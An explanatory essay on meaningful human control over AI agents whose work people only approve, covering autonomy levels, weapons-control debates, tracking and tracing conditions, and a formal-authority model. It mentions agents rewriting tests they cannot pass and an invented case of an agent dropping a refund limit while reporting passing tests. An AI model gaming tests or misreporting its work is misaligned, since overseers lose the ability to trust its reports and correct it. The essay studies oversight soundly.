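# Meaningful human control when people only approve the work of AI agents

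## What an approver of an AI agent's work does

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or a code editor. A person gives the agent a short instruction and later receives finished work, such as a change to a company's software. Often the person then only has to accept or refuse the work. An approver, or someone in the approval role, may accept or refuse an agent's work but took little part in producing it. Employers, regulators and the makers of agents rely on approvers to keep agents under control. Meaningful human control requires more than a right of veto. The system's actions must respond to human reasons, and others must be able to fairly hold a person responsible for them. Whether approvers have this kind of control is an open question, and philosophy, economics and several decades of research into the supervision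 of machines are all relevant to it.

### The parts of a task

Definitions of an agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four tests to choose 30 products for study and did not offer a new definition. A product had to be able to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It had to pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things on a computer, rather than only converse as a plain chatbot does, and to handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

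Any task that one party hands to another has five parts: setting the goal, planning the steps, doing them, checking the result, and authorising the result to take effect. *Minions*, from the payments company Stripe, describes how these parts are divided when the company's own coding agents do the work. A run typically starts with an engineer's message in the office chat program and ends with a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code, and nobody intervenes in between. The agent works on an isolated machine, where it decides how to make the change and writes it. Ordinary programs check the style of the code and run the relevant tests from a stock of more than three million. If tests fail, the agent gets one more attempt. The engineer then looks at the code. If it seems good, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a colleague to review it; if not,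 the engineer sends further instructions or finishes the job by hand.

People at Stripe still set the goal and authorise the work. The agent plans and does the work, and automated tests and human reviewers check it. Engineers can follow the agent's steps on a web page while it works, but according to the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, they cannot interrupt or steer a run.

The same post puts the output at over 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all reviewed by humans and none containing human-written code. InfoQ (2026) reported that figure in March. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, agents began 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's yearly report. That share includes hobbyists as well as firms, and it doesn't measure how many of the pull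 requests a person examined. Companies seem to have moved more slowly. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies. Of these, 95 percent had introduced coding agents, yet as of March 2026 agents accounted for 10.8 percent of merge requests, another name for pull requests.

### In the loop and on the loop

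People usually describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human gave responses that developers could use to train the system further. The user of an AI agent now has all three roles at once, while also trying to get work done.

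"On the loop" describes a looser arrangement than "in the loop". In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the consulting company Cognizant, explained that his firm uses "in the loop" when a person must sign off on any transaction an agent initiates. When a person is "on the loop", agents make more of the decisions themselves and the person steps in for transactions that need review, such as those outside the agent's usual scope. Sometimes a second agent flags these transactions. Control engineers knew both patterns long before. Some automatic processes keep running while a supervisor checks on them occasionally, and others carry out one instruction, report, and wait for the next.

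An approver whose consent the agent needs is in the loop by this usage. But the two phrases only describe the point at which a person's consent comes in, not how much that person knows about the work. The industry analyst Fern Halper objected to them in the same article because someone who reasons through the work and someone who looks at output and clicks "approved" are both in the loop.

### Five roles for the user

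*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer division. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They name the levels after what is left for the user to do.

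| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Direct the work and call on the agent for parts of it |
| Collaborator | User and agent together | Edit the plan and the work, or take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Give preferences and expertise, pause the agent, request changes |
| Approver | The agent | Accept or refuse certain actions, supply passwords and other missing items |
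| Observer | The agent | Read the activity log, or switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues compare the user's roles by imagining one agent, with fixed abilities and tools, that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator decides to search for reports first and analyse data later, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent: the agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites it and takes on the data analysis, and the two work in parallel on a shared document.

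A user who moves from collaborator to consultant gives up direct access to the work. A consultant who dislikes the plan tells the agent and waits for a new version, and may have no way to edit the text or take over. The consultant can still influence every stage, because the agent asks which literature to explore and which references to trust.

At the next step, the user becomes an approver and the agent stops asking these questions. It shows the approver its plan only for information. The agent chooses its sources and datasets, and turns to the user when it is stuck, needs a credential, or is about to do something consequential. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent working with a consultant may ask what the user wants from a report before writing it. An agent working with an approver has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks for confirmation. If the approver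 refuses, it offers other formats to choose from. The approver therefore responds to options the agent has framed, instead of contributing a preference the agent did not have, as the consultant does. Before the run, however, the approver can specify which actions will need consent.

An observer loses the power to refuse single actions and retains only the emergency switch.

A single product can span more than one level. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from collaborator to approver, with consent required for sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser did not ask for such consent once it had its instruction. Coding tools that run in a terminal required confirmation for file edits and commands, while several browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Reviewers also sometimes do more than approve or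 reject. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests made by agents from May to July 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), in 78.9 percent of them a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and fixed it. A developer who repairs the code by hand is closer to a collaborator than an approver. Approval alone was therefore the less common practice in the projects they studied, which were GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

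The approver Feng and colleagues describe mostly answers questions while the agent is running, whereas someone who approves a finished pull request makes one decision on all the work at the end. Both are approvers because they decide on work they did little to shape. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal.

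Approving an agent's work properly takes much more than reading a summary. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver must judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, follow the agent's plan across many steps, and keep track of what the agent has already done and what state the work is in. They think current interfaces do not support these demands on memory and attention.

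### An example: the refund limit

The following case is invented but resembles an ordinary agent run at Stripe. An engineer at an online retailer asks a coding agent to rewrite the code that determines who gets a refund and how much. The agent changes 2,400 lines in 60 files, reports that all tests pass, and asks to merge. The engineer looks through the changes for ten minutes and approves them. One of the changes removed a limit on how much the system will refund.

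Reviewing 2,400 lines in ten minutes means reading four lines a second, or spending ten seconds on each file. At that speed the engineer can notice that a file has an odd name or that a whole function is gone, but can hardly work out what each change does to a refund. The report about the tests may also be true even if the code is wrong, since nobody might have written a test for the limit, or the agent might have altered the test along with the code.

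The engineer set the goal and authorised the result, while the agent planned and did the work. Checking was split between the tests and the engineer, and neither caught the missing limit. Nobody forced the engineer to approve the new code, and a refusal would have kept it out.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who use AI systems at work. It distinguishes authority, which belongs to whoever issues a decision, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify the decision or absorb its consequences. The engineer has both, at least formally. Lee and colleagues add that the person using an AI system may not have chosen how autonomous it would be. The engineer's employer may have bought the agent, chosen its permissions and set a weekly target for merged changes.

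### The argument that approvers lack control

On a pessimistic view, the engineer could only say yes or no, which does not amount to control. The argument for this view has five premises.

1. Meaningful control requires that the outcome answer to the person's own reasons.
2. A right to accept or refuse provides this only to someone who can judge the proposal independently of the agent.
3. People who take little part in the work lose that ability.
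4. Review at the moment of approval does not restore it.
5. The approver has no other means of control.

Therefore the approver has authority without meaningful control.

The first premise sets the standard and comes from philosophical work on tracking. The engineer had a reason to keep the refund limit, namely that the company does not want to pay out unlimited sums. The outcome tracks that reason if removing the limit would have led to a refusal or a correction. It is not enough that the engineer wanted a good result and consented to this one.

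Premise 2 applies that standard to approval. Suppose the engineer's only ground for approval is the agent's report that the tests pass. The agent could have sent the same report with code that kept the limit or code that dropped it, and the engineer would have approved either version. The approval then depends on the report and hardly at all on the code. Mitchell and colleagues similarly write that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

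Premise 3 concerns what happens to people. It can describe a single task, in which the engineer did not choose the 60 files and does not know why each had to change. It can also describe a career, in which someone who has handed over such work for years no longer knows refund code well enough to spot the fault. Mitchell and colleagues hold a version of the second claim, that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities needed for oversight.

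Premise 4 rules out the natural reply that the engineer can read the code before approving it. As stated, it covers careful reviews as well as hasty ones, so showing that ten minutes is too short would not be enough to establish the premise.

The conclusion does not follow without the fifth premise, which is easy to overlook. Premises 1 to 4 show at most that approval gives the engineer no control. The engineer might still have control by other means, such as an instruction that the limit must stay, permissions that keep the agent out of certain files, or a way to halt refunds and restore the old code once the losses appear.

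The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that approvers have meaningful control has to reject at least one of its five premises. The first two are claims about what control is, and call for philosophical argument. The third and fourth are claims about human ability, which experiments and field studies can test, and they may hold for some people and tasks but not others. Whether the fifth is true depends on the limits each employer sets on its agents and the powers it gives to the people who approve their work.

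## What makes human control meaningful

According to premise 1, control is meaningful only if the outcome depends on the person's own reasons. The idea grew out of a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. That debate covered the role of human approvers from the beginning.

### From the "fire" button to the UN talks

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, published by Article 36, a non-profit that works on weapons regulation. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks. Article 36 based the requirement on two premises. One is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person does not have substantive control if they merely approve, pressing a "fire"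 button because a computer indicates it, with no clear awareness of the situation.

In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a similar point with the image of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. According to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Horowitz and Scharre also criticised the continued use of the phrase "meaningful human control" while people neither agreed on its meaning nor had a clear way to apply it. Calvert thinks people now agree on minimum requirements. The weapon must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings. People must be able to intervene in time, and someone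 must be accountable. These requirements do not include a test of whether a particular person has control.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, which dates from 2012, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment over the use of force. But a person can exercise judgment without having control. A commander can use judgment when sending out a weapon, hours before it attacks anything, and have no influence on what it does afterwards. Similarly, an engineer can form a careful opinion of an agent's code without affecting the code the company runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite one argument for the word "control", which was that "judgment" is more passive. Liu and Xu write that the United States has in turn criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous,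 though the word "appropriate" is not much more precise.

The UN drafts combine the two words in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It appears in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a version of the text that a group of government experts has worked on under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. As ThePrint explained in March 2026, the phrase describes a measure to ensure that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention comply with the law of war. States argued over its meaning at a session in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The chair has since moved the phrase from the part of the text about existing law to the part about duties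 specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory committee. According to UN transcripts, Turkey said that the references to control and judgment do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

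The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 states also wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The parties agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The experts may recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). At the end of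 2026, diplomats still have no binding rule and no settled definition of meaningful human control. Philosophers have offered definitions precise enough to test on the case of the missing refund limit.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their definition on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in the brain, upbringing and circumstances. A compatibilist can ask what kind of process led to an action, and that process may run partly through a machine. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape ordinary causes, handing a decision to a machine might end that responsibility at once.

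Fischer and Ravizza say that a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action. One of its two conditions is that the process leading to the action is moderately responsive to reasons: in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Agoraphobia can make the process unresponsive. Someone with the phobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that there is every reason to go out, and still stay indoors. Fischer and Ravizza consider other circumstances only to find out how the actual process works, and don't require that the person could have brought them about.

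The process must also be the person's own. People take ownership of it by believing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion undermine ownership because the person then acts on someone else's reasons.

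An engineer who approves every change that passes the tests, knowing how little they cover, is like the person with the coin. The engineer owns this method, but it responds poorly to reasons, because the engineer will approve a faulty change whenever the tests miss the fault.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions from a single mind to people and machines working together. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition, which requires the behaviour of the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, to vary with the relevant human moral reasons. They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On that theory, a person knows something only if they have a true belief that they would not hold if it were false and would hold if it were true.

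In their example, a tennis fan sees Roger Federer serve for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain has interrupted play, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer does win once play resumes. The fan's belief is true and reasonable but isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Likewise, if no test covers the refund limit, an engineer who believes the limit is intact because the tests pass doesn't know that it is, even when the belief is true.

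Tracking has a side that concerns facts and a side that concerns reasons. The people or the machine must register the relevant facts, and the system must then act on what those facts mean to the people concerned. For the retailer's wish to cap refunds, this yields three tests:

- If the new code dropped the limit, the code would not take effect.
- If the new code kept the limit and was otherwise sound, it would take effect.
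- If the retailer had good reason to abolish the limit, the first two results would change accordingly.

The engineer in the refund example fails the first test. An engineer who refuses every proposal passes the first test but fails the second. Both give the same answer to good and bad code, so neither engineer's decision depends on whether the code keeps to the limit.

A system can also give good results for a while by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It performed well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Test results can mislead an approver in the same way, because code that passes its tests is usually sound.

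No system responds to every reason in every circumstance, so someone has to set a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let this threshold vary with the setting. For instance, they would require a healthcare robot to respond better to signs of distress than a shop robot.

The tracking condition also leaves open which humans' reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio addressed this in work on self-driving cars, which Calvert summarises. They arranged reasons by their distance from the action. Near (proximal) reasons concern how a system carries out a strategy, and distant (distal) reasons concern why it adopts that strategy. A driver's reasons are near, while a society's values and norms are distant. In the refund example, the engineer's wish for tidier code is a near reason. The company's wish not to pay out unlimited sums is more distant, and the law on refunds is more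 distant still. The agent's code served the engineer's reason but defeated the company's. The engineer could have compared the code with the instruction line by line without noticing this, because the instruction contained only the near reason.

Tracking does not require anyone to take part in the work or even approve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Planners can keep it under control by giving it separate lanes, away from them. At the retailer, the finance department could cap refunds in the payment system, where the agent could not change the cap, and adjust it whenever the department's policy changes. Payments would then track the department's reasons whatever the agent did to the refund code and whoever approved it, even if nobody in the department had seen the code.

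### Tracing

The tracing condition comes from ownership. Philosophers of responsibility use the term "tracing" for cases where a person has no control at the time of an action but had it earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, yet the driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With machines, responsibility can also trace from one person to another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

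Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Since nobody meets both conditions, there is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

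A coding agent can produce the same division. Its developer may know that the agent sometimes rewrites a test it cannot pass, but assume that customers will check the tests. The engineer at the retailer knows who will have to explain a bad merge, but assumes that passing tests mean sound code. The engineer fails the tracing condition because they lack the necessary understanding. Since the approval did not track the limit either, the engineer satisfies neither condition.

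Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the understanding needed for tracing as knowledge of a system's capabilities and possible effects, rather than of every detail of one proposal. An engineer who knows that no test covers the refund limit, that the agent may remove such limits and that the losses could be large understands a good deal before opening the first file. Another engineer might read all 2,400 lines and miss their significance because they don't know enough about refunds. Tracing can hold even when tracking fails. If the well-informed engineer approves the code without reading it, the outcome doesn't reflect the company's reasons, but it traces to a person who knew what could happen.

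The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to satisfy. An engineer who had the skill and time to look meets it even without looking, but someone whose employer allows ten minutes for 60 files hardly does. Requiring people to understand something also doesn't make them able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the need for closer supervision, the means to switch it off at once, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators. An official procedure can require a general to weigh all this, but many generals may not be able to.

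An approver can sometimes find out in advance whether the role is workable. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that pilots who fly with automatic collision avoidance should check before a flight, or have others check, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If a pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility for a later collision may trace back to that omission. Designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. The engineer would similarly need to check whether the review tool and the schedule leave any chance of noticing a missing limit.

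At the UN talks, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also called users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. Calvert and colleagues have tried to measure control over automated cars. Calvert says their model scores how far each person connected with a car can exert meaningful control over it.

### An attentive approver and an absent one

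Two variants of the refund example show that attention and control are different. In the first, the engineer spends two days on the code, understands it and finds that the limit is missing. But the agent aims only to pass the tests, and after each refusal it submits another version that drops the limit somewhere else. In the second, the engineer is on holiday and has set the agent's work to merge automatically. The agent keeps the limit because the company's written policy contains one, and it would have changed the limit if the policy had been different.

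The attentive engineer satisfies the tracing condition. The agent alone does not satisfy the tracking condition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system. Together, the agent and the engineer do respond to the company's reason, because the engineer's refusals keep the faulty code out. This control is limited, since the engineer can prevent a bad result but cannot obtain the rewrite the company wanted. If the agent could also issue refunds while it worked, a refusal at the end would come too late to stop them.

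The absent engineer examines nothing, but the outcome still follows the company's reasons, so tracking holds and meaningful human control depends on tracing. Tracing also holds if the engineer tested the agent before leaving, knows which kinds of policy it tends to misread and accepts responsibility for whatever merges during the holiday. If the company instead switched on automatic merging without anyone understanding the agent, tracing fails, and the system is not under meaningful human control even though the limit is safe.

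The same disagreement appears in the debate on weapons. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that nobody needs to be involved at that stage if commanders have followed proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can have control from far away and ahead of time. But they object to his assumption that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. On this view, meaningful human control does not require approval, and approval alone is not enough for it.

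### Conditions for designers and overseers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for a designer to work from. Four properties connect them to design in more concrete terms, and the table applies each one to the refund example.

| Property | The refund example |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit range of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and stays within it | Nobody specified that the agent could reorganise the refund code but not change who gets how much |
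| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities | The engineer took "rewrite" to mean tidier code with the same refunds, but the instruction did not convey this to the agent |
| People have ability and authority that match their responsibility | The engineer had authority over all 60 files but time to understand only a few |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility | The record of the merge leads to the engineer, who did not know that the decision involved a limit |

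The explicit range of situations has a precedent in automated driving, where designers specify the roads and conditions in which a vehicle can operate. Meaningful human control requires them to specify also where it ought to operate, since a machine may be able to do things that nobody should ask of it. The links must work in both directions. After a loss, the company must be able to find the human decision behind it, which a complete approval log makes possible. But the people who made that decision must also have understood its moral weight at the time, which the log does not ensure.

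Of the four properties, the match between ability, authority and responsibility is the most directly relevant to approvers. A person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. A manager may have the final say on hiring but sign off an AI system's recommendations without assessing any candidate. This manager has authority without the ability to use it well. The employer could improve the match by giving the manager more time and information, or less responsibility. All four properties come in degrees. A system must have each of them to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four may not be enough.

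Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to be effective, a person overseeing a system needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The engineer at the retailer had causal power, at least over the merge, but poor access to knowledge, because neither the tests nor a quick look revealed the missing limit. Self-control is harder to judge from the outside. An engineer who suspects a fault but approves anyway, out of exhaustion or fear of missing a weekly target, may lack it. The engineer presumably had fitting intentions, but an approver who only wants to clear the queue does not, even with plenty of time and expertise.

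These conditions identify failures that tracking and tracing describe only indirectly. If an approver doesn't take the company's reasons into account, tracking fails whether the approver was ignorant, exhausted or indifferent, but better information would help only the ignorant approver. But Sterz and colleagues' conditions concern a particular overseer, so they do not show that a system without an overseer is out of control. The engineer on holiday cannot exercise effective oversight, yet the company's reasons may still govern the result.

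### Objections and replies

People who call for meaningful human control often don't say what the control is for, and different purposes require different arrangements. If the retailer wants safety, it should place a person wherever that person prevents the most errors, which may be far from the final approval. If it wants someone to be responsible, it needs a person with enough information to form a justified belief about the code, even if this prevents few additional errors. A third possible purpose is respect for human dignity, which matters more in a decision to kill than in a decision about a refund. A fourth is to let the people affected understand and challenge a decision, which would require the retailer to give customers information and a way to appeal. Finally, an institution may want human control because it inspires trust, and the appearance of control may be enough for that.

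Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they do state their purposes, which are to avoid unreasonable risks, preserve human responsibility and ensure that there is someone to turn to when things go wrong. This answers the charge of vagueness, but an approval can serve one of these purposes without serving another. An engineer might understand an agent well and accept responsibility for its work, yet catch no faults that the tests miss. That approval would preserve responsibility without improving safety. So a company that requires approval for both responsibility and safety needs separate evidence that it achieves each.

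Another objection is that the phrase "meaningful human control" has too many meanings. Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition, and each of its three words can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" can describe the control or the human, and in the second case only someone with suitable abilities or training counts. It can also describe the things people want to keep control over, such as judgments of what is good. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a person affected by the decision or a government. The word may also refer to a human-like style of control, which a machine could exercise. "Control" can cover the data developers use to train a system, its inputs and outputs, or the choice of where to use AI at all.

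The tracking condition allows the human-like reading, because a machine could satisfy it without any person taking part in a particular decision. Some philosophers deny that machines can act for moral reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need not claim that they can. The reasons in their definition belong to humans, and a system only has to vary its behaviour with them, as the cap in the payment system does. For the other meanings, the remedy is to specify who is supposed to control what. For approvers, the question is whether they control which of the agent's results take effect. A government or a software designer may also have other kinds of control, but those do not make up for an approver's lack of this one.

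Critics can also argue that tracking is too easy to satisfy. If any human's reasons count, a coding agent that its vendor built to maximise the number of merges would seem to be under meaningful human control, because it tracks the vendor's wish for impressive figures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under control and still do wrong. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. Both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands the weapon.

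The case of the commander is a weaker objection than it looks. People blame the commander because the attack was under the commander's control, and a definition that denied this would provide an excuse. For the vendor, the reply is that only relevant reasons count, and a wish for impressive figures is not relevant to who should get a refund. The system must also respond to relevant reasons across a wide range of circumstances, which rules out lucky matches like the wolves in the snow, and tracing separately requires understanding. These replies defeat the charge that almost anything satisfies the theory, but they depend heavily on what counts as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about which reasons a system should follow.

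Premise 1 is stricter than the tracking condition on this point because it concerns the approver's own reasons. A system can be under meaningful human control through its designers or owner while its approver controls nothing. The argument needs premise 1 only as a claim about when the approver has control, and that claim is hard to deny. If code would have taken effect whatever the engineer's reasons were, the engineer did not control it, even if the code is good. A stronger premise, that every system must follow its approver's reasons, would be false, as the cap in the payment system shows, but the argument doesn't need it.

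The approver's own reasons can still be far removed from individual decisions. The engineer on holiday may want only that refunds follow company policy, and an agent that follows the policy does what the engineer wants. The engineer controls this outcome, rather than merely agreeing with it, only if a change of mind before or during the holiday could have changed the result.

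## The right to decide and actual influence over the decision

According to premise 2, a right to accept or refuse makes the outcome depend on the approver's reasons only if the approver can judge the proposal independently of the agent. Firms faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because directors and managers also approve plans that others wrote. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A person can have formal authority without real authority. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what divisions propose.

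### Proposing and ratifying

Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), divided decisions in organisations into four steps: initiation (drawing up a proposal), ratification (deciding whether it goes ahead), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring the results and rewarding or penalising the people responsible). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations tend to give decision management and decision control to different people, which protects the owners.

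An AI agent bears none of the financial consequences of a bad refund rule, so the same reasoning favours having someone else ratify its work. But decision control includes monitoring as well as ratification, and an engineer who approves the refund code but never learns how much it later paid out does no monitoring.

The engineer may also misjudge what they are approving. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a clear division of labour in which users decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The missing refund limit does not fit this division. For the retailer, how much a customer can get back is part of what the software should do, but the agent decided it while working out how to rewrite the code, and the engineer approved the policy change thinking it was only a technical one.

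*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes something similar at the companies that develop AI. Senior staff there still make consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its agents "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. These people have formal authority, but the percentage doesn't measure how much real authority they have. Anthropic has also acknowledged that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

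### A model of checking and approving

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a sensible person might approve something without looking at it. Their decision maker corresponds to the approver. Their "agent" is a human subordinate, such as a division manager, who looks for projects and recommends one. At most one project goes ahead. At first all projects look alike, and at least one would do so much damage that nobody would want to pick at random. Applied to an approver and an AI agent, the symbols have these meanings:

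- *E* is the probability that the approver becomes informed, which means learning what every option is worth. The approver chooses *E* by deciding how much effort to put into checking.
- *e* is the probability that the agent becomes informed and so has an option to propose.
- *B* is the approver's benefit from the option that suits the approver best.
- *α* (alpha) is the share of *B* that the approver can expect from the option the agent prefers. In the simplest version, that option is worth either *B* or nothing to the approver, and *α* is the probability that it suits the approver.
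- *g*(*E*) is what it costs the approver to become informed with probability *E*.

An informed approver picks the best option, whatever the agent has proposed, and gets *B*. An uninformed approver ratifies any proposal that arrives, because it is worth *αB* on average and a refusal is worth nothing. If neither the approver nor the agent is informed, nothing goes ahead. The approver's expected payoff is therefore

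*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The approver always has formal authority, but the agent has real authority when it makes a proposal and the approver is uninformed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Without a check, the approver can expect *eαB*, and an informed approver gets *B*. Each small increase in *E* therefore brings a gain at the rate (1 − *αe*)*B*. The approver should check more until this gain equals the cost of a little more checking, *g*′(*E*). Aghion and Tirole derive this condition for any benefit and for any checking cost that rises ever more steeply. Three simplifications that are not in their paper reduce it to easy arithmetic: *B* is 1, the checking cost is *E*²/2, and *e* is fixed. The approver then chooses

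*E* = 1 − *αe*.

In the paper, *e* varies because subordinates work harder when their superior is less likely to overrule them. This gives a manager an extra reason to check less. That reason doesn't obviously apply when an AI agent puts the same effort into a task however likely its approver is to refuse the result.

Suppose nine out of ten of the agent's proposals suit the approver, so *α* is 0.9. If the agent finds something to propose half the time (*e* = 0.5), the approver chooses *E* = 0.55, and the agent's real authority is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. If a better agent finds something 95 percent of the time, *E* falls to 0.145 and the agent's real authority rises to about 0.81. The approver has the same rights as before and is no more careless, but gains less from checking because the agent is more likely to come up with a suitable proposal.

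The approver's payoff, after subtracting the cost of checking, also rises from 0.60 to 0.87. An approver who cares only about results should therefore welcome this loss of real authority.

The gain depends on *α*. Suppose only two in ten of the agent's proposals suit the approver, who still believes nine in ten do. The approver then checks as little as before and gets a benefit of about 0.31 before costs, instead of the expected 0.88.

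| Situation | *e* | *E* | Agent's real authority | Benefit before checking cost | Benefit after checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent; *α* is 0.9, as the approver believes | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Stronger agent; *α* is 0.9, as the approver believes | 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Weaker agent; approver believes 0.9, but *α* is 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
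| Stronger agent; approver believes 0.9, but *α* is 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
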